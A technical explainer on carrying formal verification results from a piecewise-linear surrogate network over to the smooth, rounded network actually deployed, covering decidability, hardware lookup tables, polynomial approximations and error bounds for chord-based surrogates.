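# Transferring properties proved on a piecewise-linear surrogate to the deployed smooth network

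## Why a proof about one network needs an argument before it covers another

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that proves mathematical statements about trained neural networks, such as that a controller never commands more than a given torque or that no small change to an image alters its label. Testing checks only the inputs somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated region, usually infinitely many. The most exact tools work on networks built from piecewise-linear functions, but many networks use smooth ones, and the computer that runs a network calculates something slightly different from its mathematical definition. So a proof often applies to a network that is only similar to the one an engineer wants to deploy, and somebody has to show that the result also holds for the deployed network.

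### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers through which numbers pass once, from input to output. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function. The layer multiplies its input x by A, adds b, and applies the activation function to the result; the network is the composition of its layers. Each neuron thus forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and passes that sum, its pre-activation, through a fixed function of one variable. Without the activation functions the whole stack would collapse into a single linear map plus a constant. Four of them matter here:

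- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z))
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution

ReLU is piecewise-linear: it consists of finitely many straight pieces (two) that join at a breakpoint (zero). The other three are smooth curves.

A specification consists of an input region and a condition on the outputs. The region is often a box, with an interval for each input, and the condition is usually a set of linear inequalities. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of local robustness that fits this form. For one correctly labelled image, the score of the correct label must stay above the score of every other label whenever each pixel changes by at most some radius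 r.

A verifier checks a property by looking for a violation. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) formulate the query as whether any input in the region produces an output that breaks the condition. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds throughout the region. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always produces either a proof or a counterexample. (Isac and colleagues also require that a sound verifier never report a violation when the property holds.) A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes return "unknown".

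### What straight pieces buy

One of Bollig's examples is a network with two inputs and three hidden ReLU neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output adds the first two values and subtracts the third, which gives max(x₁, x₂). Suppose the specification requires the output to stay at or below 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Since x₂ is never negative in this region, ReLU(x₂) is x₂ and ReLU(−x₂) is zero. Only the neuron with pre-activation x₁ − x₂ can be on either side of its breakpoint, so the proof has two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₁; otherwise it is x₂. Both are linear functions that stay at or below 1 in this region.

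The same approach works for any ReLU network. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses "phase" to mean the linear piece that a neuron is on. Once a solver fixes the phase of every neuron, the query becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that standard algorithms can solve. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2^n combinations of phases, so solving finitely many linear programs settles any such query, which is why complete verifiers exist.

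A hundred neurons allow about 10^30 combinations of phases, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Solvers avoid checking most of these combinations individually. Ehlers's solver fixes a few phases at a time, and when the linear program for a partial choice has no solution, it discards every way of completing that choice. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) gives an exact method for piecewise-linear activations with any number of pieces. It splits the set of possible values at each breakpoint, though the number of sets can grow exponentially.

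Tanh and sigmoid can't be split into a finite list of linear cases. Neither is straight on any interval, so however finely a solver cuts a neuron's range, every part is still curved. Verifiers usually enclose the curve between an upper and a lower straight line and reason about the band between them. The band also contains values that the neuron never produces, and Zhang and colleagues note that verifiers that work this way return "unknown" for some networks that are robust. Cutting the range more finely narrows the band, but may never narrow it enough if the property holds with no margin.

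### Whether an exact verifier for tanh and sigmoid can exist

Researchers disagree about whether the reachability problem is decidable for activations like sigmoid and tanh. Antal and colleagues remark in passing, without a proof or citation, that it is "in most cases undecidable", which would mean that no algorithm, however slow, always gets the answer right. Isac and colleagues, who studied the question itself, instead tied it to a problem in logic that has been open since the 1950s.

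Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, order and the usual logical operators. He then asked whether this remains true when the statements may also contain the exponential function e^x. Replacing each y = sigmoid(x) with the equivalent equation (e^x + 1) · y = e^x turns a verification query about a sigmoid network into such a statement, and the same approach works for tanh. An algorithm that decides statements with e^x would therefore also decide every verification query about a sigmoid or tanh network.

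Isac and colleagues also proved a converse, but for a larger family of networks. They start from a hypothetical complete verifier and use the activation functions to recover the natural logarithm, from which they build multiplication and a restricted form of the exponential. For x between 0 and 1 the construction rests on the identity

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x),

where NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1) is a little-used activation function. The proof needs it, and Isac and colleagues list its removal as future work. Their equivalence therefore holds for networks that may mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh it shows that verification is no harder than Tarski's problem; it could be easier.

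Tarski's problem is open, but Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, which limits how many algebraic relations can hold among numbers and their exponentials, is true. A proof that sigmoid or tanh verification is undecidable would therefore refute the conjecture, so the remark by Antal and colleagues looks too strong. The conjecture was still unproved in November 2026, when D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) assumed it to derive new results in *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*. In the same month, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) wrote in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that decidability for activations such as tanh rests on "contested hypotheses".

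*Verisig* (2018) settles one special case, proving that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights. Bournez and colleagues prove that a different question is undecidable: whether a network that receives its own output as its next input, with no limit on the number of rounds, ever reaches a given region. Their result holds even for ReLU networks four neurons wide, so it does not depend on the activation being curved. They also cite lower bounds showing that exact verification with arctan, ELU or the Gaussian is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That list does not name tanh or sigmoid. The translation above does not cover GELU, because Φ is an integral with no formula in terms of exponentials.

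Allowing a small tolerance changes how hard verification is. Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier that must answer yes if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden set, must answer no if every output stays more than 2δ away, and may give either answer in between. With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, as is exact verification of ReLU networks. Part of their proof replaces the smooth network with a ReLU network whose outputs differ from it by at most δ/4, a difference small enough for the tolerance to cover. A practical proof that goes through a piecewise-linear surrogate uses the same idea, but requires someone to compute the tolerance.

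Verifiers such as GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, now handle smooth activations directly. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) explains that these verifiers split an activation's range at chosen points and propagate straight-line bounds through the parts. Using a piecewise-linear surrogate is therefore optional, and it appeals mostly to people who want to use an exact solver or already have tools built for ReLU.

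### Three functions that share a name

In conversation "the network" can mean any of three functions, and the difference matters as soon as one of them has a proof attached.

The original network, f, is the trained network with its smooth activations, treated as a function on real numbers. Nobody runs f, since no computer evaluates tanh to infinitely many digits. The surrogate, g, has the same weights and layers but replaces each smooth activation with a piecewise-linear function. The verifier proves the property on g. The deployed program, p, is the code and hardware that produce the outputs in use. It may read tanh from a lookup table, hold its weights as small integers (a quantized network), and round after every operation.

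A proof about g doesn't establish anything about f or p until someone has bounded how far the functions differ. Suppose f is a single neuron, f(x) = tanh(x), and the specification requires an output of at most 0.9 for every x between 0 and 1.5. The surrogate g joins the points of the tanh curve at x = 0, 1 and 2 with straight lines. On the input region, g is largest at x = 1.5, where it equals (0.762 + 0.964) / 2 = 0.863. A complete verifier quickly proves the property for g, and the proof is correct. But tanh(1.5) is 0.905, and f violates the specification for every input between about 1.472 and 1.5. The proof doesn't carry over to f because g is 0.042 below f at x = 1.5, which is more than the 0.037 margin by which g meets the specification.

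A surrogate can also violate a specification that the original network satisfies. If the specification instead requires an output of at least 0.88 for x between 1.5 and 2, f satisfies it, since f never drops below 0.905 there. But g is only 0.863 at x = 1.5, so the verifier reports a counterexample. Anyone who finds a counterexample on a surrogate should run that input through the original network before retraining it.

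The deployed program p can agree with either f or g on whether the specification holds. With the earlier limit of 0.9, suppose p calculates tanh accurately and then rounds to the nearest eighth. At x = 1.5 it outputs 0.875 and meets the specification that f violates. If it rounds to the nearest hundredth instead, it outputs 0.91 and violates the specification too. Verifying p directly, without f and g, can also be hard. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantized networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than any problem in NP.

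### The job in outline

The engineer first checks what p computes where the design says "tanh" or "GELU", because a proof about a surrogate for the wrong curve is not useful. For each neuron, they then compute a pre-activation range, an interval proved to contain every value that can enter its activation function. Over that range they choose the straight pieces of g and record the neuron error e, the largest difference between the smooth activation and its replacement. The weights of later layers can amplify or cancel these errors, so the engineer must separately calculate an output gap ε, a proved upper bound on the difference between the outputs of f and g over the whole input region. They tighten the specification by a margin that covers this gap (proving that g stays below c − ε shows that f stays below c). The margin must also cover a separate bound on the rounding and table errors between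 f and p. The verifier then runs on g. The two main variations are to include the errors in the verification problem as extra uncertainty at each neuron, an approach with roots in the interval abstraction of Pulina and Tacchella, and to deploy g itself, which removes the gap between f and g but leaves the rounding. Using more pieces shrinks the neuron errors but gives the solver more cases to consider.

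## What the deployed program computes in place of the activation function

Processors add, multiply and compare numbers, but few have a circuit that calculates tanh or GELU to full accuracy. Software can build these functions from simpler operations, but this takes tens or even hundreds of clock cycles per evaluation, according to *Mugi* (Price, Vellaisamy and colleagues, 2026). Programs for phones, microcontrollers and AI accelerators often use approximations that need less computation, such as a lookup table, a short polynomial or a few straight lines, so the function that runs may differ from the "tanh" named in the model file.

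Sometimes the difference is already in the formula. GELU is x · Φ(x), but Price and colleagues note that programmers commonly approximate it by

GELU(x) ≈ (x/2) · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³))).

The two curves differ by up to about 0.0005, near x = ±2.7. More precise arithmetic doesn't remove this difference, because the curves are different functions. On a GPU, the tanh in this formula may be a library routine or a single approximate hardware instruction, depending on the compiler's settings. The routine and the instruction have different error bounds, so the engineer needs to check the compiled code to know which bound in the vendor's documentation applies.

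### Tables with one entry for every input

Many networks on small devices run on 8-bit integers. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* uses an integer q to represent the real number s · (q − z), where s is the step between neighbouring values and z is the integer that represents zero. An 8-bit integer has only 256 values, so a compiler can calculate every output of a function of one such integer in advance and store the outputs in a table. At run time, the program uses the integer to look up the output. Kunze's *Add 8-bit support to TABLE* added a direct 256-entry table of this kind to TOSA, a standard set of operations for neural-network hardware. Gustavsson's *TOSA* added support for the table, and for 8-bit tanh and sigmoid, to an Arm compiler.

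Suppose the table for tanh covers inputs from −4 to 4. Its 256 entries are then 8/255 = 0.0314 apart. Rounding an input to the nearest entry moves it by at most half of that, 0.0157, and since the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, the output moves by at most 0.0157 too. The output is also an 8-bit integer. Google fixes its step at 1/128 for tanh, so rounding it adds at most another 0.0039, for a total of just under 0.02. (The top of the range is an exception. The largest 8-bit integer is 127, so the program can't output more than 127/128 = 0.992, which is 0.007 below tanh(4). But the curve is so flat there that rounding the input costs almost nothing, and the total still holds.)

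Most of the lookup table's error comes from rounding its input, the neuron's weighted sum, to 8 bits. If the margin already includes that rounding, the error term for the table should cover only the rounding of its output. Otherwise the margin counts the input rounding twice.

A proof needs the exact 256 numbers in the table, and knowing which standard a chip follows may not be enough to recover them. Google accepts that some hardware will deviate slightly from the specification and says it is "impossible to provide any hard guarantees" about the results. One goal of ML Platform's *TOSA Specification* is to describe every operator's numerical behaviour precisely, which suits verification better. It is safest to read the table from the compiled network, which Gustavsson's compiler makes possible by requiring the table to be constant.

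*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) lets a company that runs a language model prove cryptographically to a client that it ran the advertised model, without revealing the weights. The arithmetic used in such proofs cannot directly express exponentials, GELU and similar functions, so Wang replaces them with lookup tables. Each table takes a 16-bit input and has 65,536 entries. Each extra bit of input would double the table's size and halve the input error. The proof covers every lookup, so it also gives an auditor evidence that these tables, and not an approximation that takes less computation, produced the answer.

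Wang found a mean error of 0.000041 for the GELU table on 100,000 sampled points. A verifier needs a worst-case bound, which can be calculated from the spacing of the table's entries. If the table runs from −8 to 8 (the range Wang gives for the exponential in softmax), its entries are 0.00024 apart. GELU's slope never exceeds 1.13 in magnitude, so rounding the input to the nearest entry changes the result by at most 0.00014, not counting any rounding of the output.

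Wang also measured how the errors build up in a 12-layer transformer. The root-mean-square error was 0.00005 with tables in one layer and 0.00014, less than three times as much, with tables in all 12. Wang says the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, absorb the errors. That may be right, but independent errors of random sign would also grow only by a factor of about √12 ≈ 3.5 over 12 layers. For some inputs, the errors could all add in the same direction, so a proved bound for the same network would be larger than the measured growth suggests.

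### Tables joined by straight lines

A table can be much shorter if the program interpolates linearly between its entries. AMD's *Lookup Table Configuration* (2026) describes a table in which each entry holds a slope and an offset for one segment of the input range. The leading bits of the input select the segment, so four bits give 16 segments. The program then multiplies the input by the slope and adds the offset. The result is a piecewise-linear function, apart from small jumps where adjacent segments don't quite meet because their slopes and offsets are rounded.

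*Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) reverse-engineers the accelerator that Apple has built into its phones since 2017 and its computers since 2020, but barely documents. The engine computes ReLU as a plain maximum, but it approximates sigmoid, tanh, GELU and the other smooth activations using tables of 33 points, or knots, joined by 32 straight segments. It finds the segment that contains the input, multiplies the input by the segment's slope and adds the intercept, all in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic (fp16). Beyond the first and last knots, the output follows the curve's asymptotes.

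Bryngelson measured worst absolute errors of 0.0034 for sigmoid, 0.0017 for tanh and 0.0059 for GELU. Neighbouring fp16 numbers just below 1 are 0.00049 apart. The sigmoid error is about seven times that spacing, so it can't come from storing the result in 16 bits alone. Because the error can exceed 0.001, a proof that an exact sigmoid output stays 0.001 below some limit doesn't guarantee that this chip's output stays below it.

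The engine also returns some odd values at zero and infinity:

- GELU(0) comes out as −0.000543 and swish(0) as −0.001259, though both functions are zero there (swish is x · sigmoid(x)). A specification that requires an output of exactly zero can therefore hold for the original network and fail on the chip.
- The engine turns NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result, into infinity as soon as it arrives. Sigmoid and tanh then return 1.0, which looks like a normal output and hides the fault that produced the NaN.
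- Softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that grows without limit, returns 0 for an infinite input.

Matrix multiplications on the M1 chip overflow once a result reaches 32,768, so infinities can arise inside a network. If softplus is then applied, it would return zero for an enormous pre-activation. The engineer can rule this out by proving that every pre-activation, and every partial sum used to compute it, stays below the limit.

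Bryngelson found that the M1 engine always returned the same bits for a given network and input, even after recompilation and regardless of what else was in the batch. This makes it possible to replace measured errors with proved error bounds. An fp16 number has only 65,536 bit patterns, so an engineer can run every input through an activation and record the largest error.

It is harder to know whether the engine ran at all. Apps reach it through Core ML, Apple's public framework, which divides a network between the CPU, the GPU and the Neural Engine and doesn't report which one ran each part. The same tanh might use the 33-knot table on one device and a different routine on another, so a bound for such an app has to cover every processor that Core ML might choose. Even within the engine, a function's name can be a poor guide to which table it uses. Bryngelson found that a sigmoid in the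 user's network goes by default to a separate high-precision table rather than the plain sigmoid one.

### Polynomials

Some systems run a network on encrypted data, or on data split into secret shares, so that the server doesn't see the user's input. Addition and multiplication are relatively easy in this setting, but smooth activations are not. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how systems that keep the data encrypted throughout replace the nonlinear functions with polynomials. One of the crudest replacements uses 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5 for GELU, and *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) credits it to a system named MPCFormer.

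| x | 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5 | GELU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.5 | −0.0001 |
| −1 | 0.375 | −0.159 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.841 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.000 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 8.000 |

The quadratic is close to GELU around x = 1, but it never falls below 0.375, and it rises again as x decreases below −1. No practical margin could cover an error of 1.5 at a single neuron. MPCFormer replaces the exponential in softmax just as roughly, and Li and colleagues explain that it compensates through knowledge distillation, which trains the altered network to imitate the original. The GELU network serves only as the teacher. The deployed network contains the quadratic, so a surrogate has to approximate the quadratic instead of GELU.

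Other systems use a polynomial only on a short interval around zero. They output a constant −c to the left of it and x − c to the right, where c is a small number and often 0. This works because GELU is nearly linear away from zero. With c = 0 and an interval from −3 to 3, the linear parts differ from GELU by at most 0.004. Li and colleagues also list systems that substitute ReLU, which differs from GELU by up to 0.17. The deployed network is then already piecewise-linear, so an exact verifier can check it directly.

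Ordinary hardware also uses polynomials. *A Systolic Array Architecture for Nonlinear Activation Functions and Softmax Computation* (Schaible, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that evaluates tanh as a polynomial of degree 9 between −2 and 2, and outputs exactly −1 or 1 outside that interval. Its worst error for inputs from −4 to 4 is 0.036, which equals 1 − tanh(2), so the worst error occurs where the circuit switches to the constant. The circuit's sigmoid switches at ±3, and its worst error of 0.047 equals 1 − sigmoid(3). The worst tanh error doesn't affect a neuron whose pre-activation stays between −2 and 2. If the pre-activation can cross 2, an arbitrarily small change in input can move the output by about 0.036, so any argument that relies on the activation being continuous fails there.

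Schaible and colleagues found that beyond some degree, adding terms to the polynomial increases the error, because high powers amplify the rounding error in x. They also compared their circuit with straight segments switched off at the same points. Segments of length 0.25 did about as well as the polynomial, with a worst error of 0.035 for tanh. Segments of length 1 had a worst error of 0.082, the largest gap between tanh and the segment joining its values at 0 and 1.

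Zeng and colleagues note that one encryption scheme, TFHE, can look up any table on encrypted data, though it is much less efficient because each encrypted message holds a single number. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference*, use TFHE only for the nonlinear functions. They look up the leading part of the input in a table and correct for the rest with the first-order term of a Taylor series, which is a straight line. To show why this precision matters, they reduced parts of the language model GPT-2 to 4 bits and measured its perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity rose from 24.4 to between 26 and 29, depending on the 4-bit format, when they reduced only the linear layers, and to 1,401 when they reduced only GELU. A network with 4-bit weights therefore doesn't necessarily have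 an equally coarse activation function.

### Integer-only networks

Some devices have no floating-point hardware, so every operation, including the activation function, has to use integers. I-BERT (Kim and colleagues, 2021), an early integer-only design for transformers, replaced all the nonlinear functions in the language model BERT with polynomials that need only integer arithmetic. I-ViT extended the approach to image models in 2023. Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks*, cite both as forerunners but use lookup tables instead.

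The scheme represents each number as C · 2^e, where C is an integer from −127 to 127 and all the numbers in a layer's output share the exponent e. The program chooses e for each input based on the largest value in the layer. About 30 different exponents occur in practice, so a table covering every combination of C and e needs only about 7,700 entries.

This makes verification harder, because the output of a neuron's activation function now depends on the other neurons in its layer. If the largest pre-activation is 3, the step 2^e is 1/32. A pre-activation of 0.6 then rounds to 0.594, and GELU returns 0.43. If another neuron's pre-activation rises to 100, the step becomes 1, so the same 0.6 rounds to 1 and GELU returns 0.84. A neuron error for this scheme has to allow for the largest step that any input in the region can cause. Shalby and colleagues also round at random during training, but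 a deployed version would have to round in a fixed way for its output to be a function of its input.

### Verifying the table itself

An engineer who knows the table can put it directly into the verification problem in place of the smooth function. In the earlier example, the network is a single neuron, tanh(x), whose output must not exceed 0.9 for x between 0 and 1.5. The exact tanh exceeds this limit when x is above 1.472. Now suppose the program uses an 8-bit table with entries at multiples of 8/255 and outputs in steps of 1/128. Inputs between 0 and 1.5 can reach only 49 entries, and the stored values never decrease from one entry to the next. The second-to-last of these entries holds 115/128 (about 0.898), and the last holds 116/128 (about 0.906). The program therefore violates the specification exactly when the input is nearer to the last entry than to the one before it, which means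 above 1.490. This argument doesn't require a neuron error, output gap or margin, and it gives the right answer between 1.472 and 1.490, where tanh exceeds the limit but the program does not.

The drawback is that there are more cases to check. ReLU has two pieces, whereas the Apple table has 32 segments and an 8-bit table has 256 entries. A directly read table is also a step function, and a solver built for ReLU may not accept its jumps. Bounds on a neuron's pre-activation can reduce the number of cases. If the pre-activation provably stays between −0.5 and 0.5, only 33 of the 256 entries in the tanh table remain.

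QNNVerifier, a tool by Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, puts tables into the problem in this way. It works on the source code of a network and not on its mathematical definition, and it proceeds in five steps:

1. The tool converts the trained network into a program in the language C.
2. The user adds "assume" statements that fix the input region and "assert" statements that express the condition on the outputs.
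3. Another program, Frama-C, calculates an interval for the value of each neuron, and QNNVerifier inserts these intervals into the code as further assumptions.
4. QNNVerifier replaces each tanh or sigmoid with a lookup table, and the chosen arithmetic operations with versions that round as the target hardware would.
5. A program checker, ESBMC, translates the code into a logical formula, and a solver searches for an input that meets every assumption and breaks an assertion.

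Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, published the method behind the tool and proved how many entries a table needs. Take an interval of length L on which the slope of the activation function never exceeds λ. If N entries are evenly spaced across it, neighbours are L/(N − 1) apart, so reading the value at a neighbouring entry is wrong by at most λL/(N − 1). To keep the error at or below e, it is enough that

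N ≥ 1 + λL/e.

The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so keeping the error within 0.01 between −20 and 20 takes a lookup table with 1 + 0.25 · 40/0.01 = 1,001 entries. Outside that interval the curve is so flat that one entry on each side is enough. The ready-made tables in QNNVerifier keep the error for sigmoid and tanh at or below 0.002. By the same formula, that would take 5,001 entries on this interval for sigmoid and 20,001 for tanh, whose maximum slope is four times as large.

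Song and colleagues introduce these tables to make the solver faster, and the deployed program may not contain them. If the program calls tanh from a math library, the table in QNNVerifier is only another surrogate, and a proof about it doesn't account for an error of up to 0.002 at each neuron. Sena and colleagues advise keeping the table error far below the step of the program's fixed-point numbers. The ready-made tables meet this condition for numbers with 6 binary digits after the point, where the step is 0.016, but not for numbers with 12, where it is 0.00024. Even with a much finer table, the proof may not hold for the program, because a tiny difference close to a rounding boundary can shift the result by a whole step. QNNVerifier lets users supply their own tables, so it is better to give it the one the program uses.

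Sena and colleagues report verifying networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. Their test networks include a small tanh classifier for iris flowers and a sigmoid network that recognises characters. Song and colleagues found their tool faster than the exact verifier Marabou on ACAS Xu, a standard set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. But those networks use ReLU, so the comparison doesn't measure how the tables affect verification time. Both papers are from 2021, and neither tests a network near the size of a transformer.

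Some programs have no single table to model. A math library may compute tanh by a long sequence of floating-point operations, and an app that uses Core ML may run on any of three processors. In such cases the engineer keeps the smooth function as the reference and still has to use a surrogate.

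## Building a piecewise-linear surrogate with a known error at each neuron

The engineer builds the surrogate layer by layer, from input to output, because each neuron's pre-activation range depends on the outputs of the previous layer.

### Finding the pre-activation range

Interval arithmetic computes the range directly from the weights and the input intervals. The largest possible pre-activation is the weighted sum plus the bias, using the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight. Swapping the ends gives the smallest. If x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between −1 and 1, the pre-activation 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 3.5. Tanh never decreases, so this neuron's output lies between tanh(−0.5) ≈ −0.462 and tanh(3.5) ≈ 0.998. The next layer takes that interval as an input.

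GELU needs more care because it falls before it rises, with a minimum of −0.170 near z = −0.75. For pre-activations between −2 and 0, its outputs at the two ends are −0.046 and 0, but it reaches −0.170 in between, so the engineer has to include the minimum whenever the range contains it. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead write such a function as the difference of two functions that never decrease. Checking the ends of the range is then enough, but the layer has twice as many activation variables.

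Interval arithmetic treats a neuron's inputs as if they varied independently, so the range is often wider than necessary. The wider range takes more pieces to cover, but e is still correct.

The range has to cover the values that occur in both f and g. From the second layer on, the same neuron receives slightly different pre-activations in the two networks, z in f and ẑ in g. Write ψ for the smooth activation and ψ̂ for its replacement. Schwartz and colleagues compare the two outputs in two steps:

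|ψ(z) − ψ̂(ẑ)| ≤ |ψ(z) − ψ(ẑ)| + |ψ(ẑ) − ψ̂(ẑ)|.

The last term is at most e only if ẑ lies in the range. We can bound the term before it using the steepest slope of ψ over the range only if both z and ẑ lie there.

If ψ̂ joins points on the curve, its values stay between the smallest and largest values of ψ, so ranges that interval arithmetic computes for f also hold for g. If ψ̂ can go outside those bounds, the engineer should widen each neuron's output interval by e before moving to the next layer.

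### How far a chord can be from the curve

The simplest replacement joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines, or chords. Let the chord ℓ join the points of ψ at a and b, let h = b − a, and let d(z) = ψ(z) − ℓ(z) be the gap between them. Pick any z between a and b and consider the function

r(t) = d(t) − d(z) · (t − a)(t − b) / ((z − a)(z − b)).

It is zero at a, at z and at b. Between two zeros of a smooth function, its slope is zero somewhere, so r′ has at least two zeros and r″ has at least one, at some point η. The chord is straight, so d″ = ψ″, and the second derivative of (t − a)(t − b) is 2. Setting r″(η) = 0 therefore gives

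d(z) = ½ ψ″(η) · (z − a)(z − b).

The size of (z − a)(z − b) is greatest at the midpoint, where it is h²/4. The error of a chord is therefore at most

e ≤ h² · max|ψ″| / 8.

No general bound of this form can have a smaller constant, because the error for a parabola equals the bound. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) shows that for az², whose second derivative is 2a, the error is exactly ah²/4 wherever the chord lies.

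For tanh, the largest value of |ψ″| is 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.77, at z ≈ ±0.66. Breakpoints 0.25 apart therefore give e ≤ 0.25² · 0.77 / 8, which rounds up to 0.0061. With the same spacing, sigmoid has an error below 0.0008, because its largest |ψ″| is 0.096. For GELU the largest value is 0.80, at z = 0, which gives e ≤ 0.0063.

For a particular chord, the engineer can often calculate the maximum error exactly. The error is greatest where the curve and the chord have the same slope m. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), so this happens where tanh(z) = ±√(1 − m). On the chord from z = 0 to z = 1, m is 0.762 and the maximum error is 0.082, whereas the general bound gives 0.097.

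### How many pieces a given error takes

Halving the spacing divides the bound by four, so the number of pieces needed for an error of e grows as 1/√e. An error 100 times smaller takes ten times as many pieces. Step functions are much less efficient because their error shrinks only in proportion to the step width. Li and colleagues use them to enclose smooth activations between a lower and an upper staircase. With steps 0.25 wide, the two staircases around tanh are up to 0.25 apart.

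Equal spacing wastes pieces where the curve is nearly straight. To give every chord the same error e, the spacing near z should be about √(8e / |ψ″(z)|). Adding up the pieces over the range then gives

number of chords ≈ (1/√8) · ∫ √|ψ″(z)| dz / √e.

The estimate becomes more accurate as e shrinks. Sasao, Frenzen and Butler (2010) studied this count in *On the number of segments needed in a piecewise linear approximation*, for circuits that calculate functions with straight segments. The version in the *Tutorials* has 1/4 in place of 1/√8 because it applies to lines that don't have to meet the curve at their ends, which can have half the error of a chord.

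The integral is 3.29 for tanh between −4 and 4. The chord bound gives the first column of counts below, and the integral gives the other two.

| Neuron error e | Equally spaced chords | Unequally spaced chords | Unequally spaced shifted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | about 12 | about 8 |
| 0.001 | 79 | about 37 | about 26 |
| 0.0001 | 249 | about 116 | about 82 |

Rebennack and Kallrath (2014), in *Continuous Piecewise Linear Delta-Approximations for Univariate Functions*, computed breakpoints for ten functions, including tanh between −5 and 5. For tanh, they needed 3, 5, 9 and 13 pieces for errors of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The integral predicts 8.4 pieces for an error of 0.01, close to the 9 they needed. Across their examples, uneven spacing reduced the number of breakpoints by up to a factor of ten. The reduction for tanh is smaller because it has no sharp peak.

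*Optimal Piecewise Linear Function Approximation for GPU-based Applications* (Berjón, Gallego and colleagues, 2015) places breakpoints to minimise the mean-square error rather than the worst error. This makes the density of breakpoints proportional to |ψ″| to the power 2/5, whereas minimising the worst error requires the power 1/2. An engineer can still use these breakpoints in a surrogate, but has to compute e separately, because a small mean-square error allows a larger error at some points.

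### Bellman's dynamic program

The formula for the spacing is approximate, and it is awkward for activation functions that a network learns during training, which can have many bends. Richard Bellman published an algorithm in 1961 that finds the best breakpoints among the points of a grid. Schwartz and colleagues apply it to activation functions, as follows:

1. Divide the range into N steps of width Δ and evaluate ψ at the N + 1 grid points.
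2. For any two grid points i and j, let E(i, j) be the largest gap between ψ and the chord from i to j, measured at the grid points between them.
3. Let V(i, q) be the smallest worst-case error for covering the range from point i to the right-hand end with at most q chords. With one chord there is no choice, so V(i, 1) = E(i, N).
4. With more chords, try every possible end j for the first chord and keep the best: V(i, q) = min over j of max(E(i, j), V(j, q − 1)).

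V(0, k) is the lowest error for k pieces, and the choices of j that led to it are the breakpoints. The running time is proportional to N³k, but computing and storing each E(i, j) once reduces this to about N³ + N²k. The stored values also give the lowest error for every number of pieces below k, which Schwartz and colleagues use to divide a budget of pieces among neurons.

For example, tanh can be approximated between 0 and 2 by two chords that meet at a grid point, with grid points 0.5 apart. The largest gap at any grid point is 0.132 if the chords meet at 0.5, 0.0813 if they meet at 1, and 0.160 if they meet at 1.5, so the algorithm chooses 1. The surrogate's true error is slightly higher, 0.0818, because the gap is largest at z = 0.53, between grid points.

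Schwartz and colleagues prove that adding (c + s)Δ covers any error between grid points, where c is the steepest slope of ψ̂ and s is the steepest slope of ψ. For tanh between −5 and 5 with 1,000 steps, this correction can be as large as (1 + 1) · 0.01 = 0.02, three times the error of chords 0.25 apart. The chord bound gives a much smaller correction. Between neighbouring grid points ψ̂ is straight, so the gap ψ − ψ̂ has the same second derivative as ψ. The gap can therefore exceed the larger of its two grid values by at most Δ² · max|ψ″| / 8, which is 0.00001 here. The larger correction is still useful if an engineer can bound the slope of a learned activation but not its second derivative.

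In their experiments, Schwartz and colleagues used 1,000 grid points per function and left out the correction because it was negligible in the cases they examined by hand. It probably was negligible, but omitting it makes their values of e estimates rather than proved bounds. Rebennack and Kallrath also test each candidate piece on a grid, but they compute the largest gap over the whole piece before accepting it. They allow their solver to overshoot the target by up to 0.00001, so a proof should add that amount to e.

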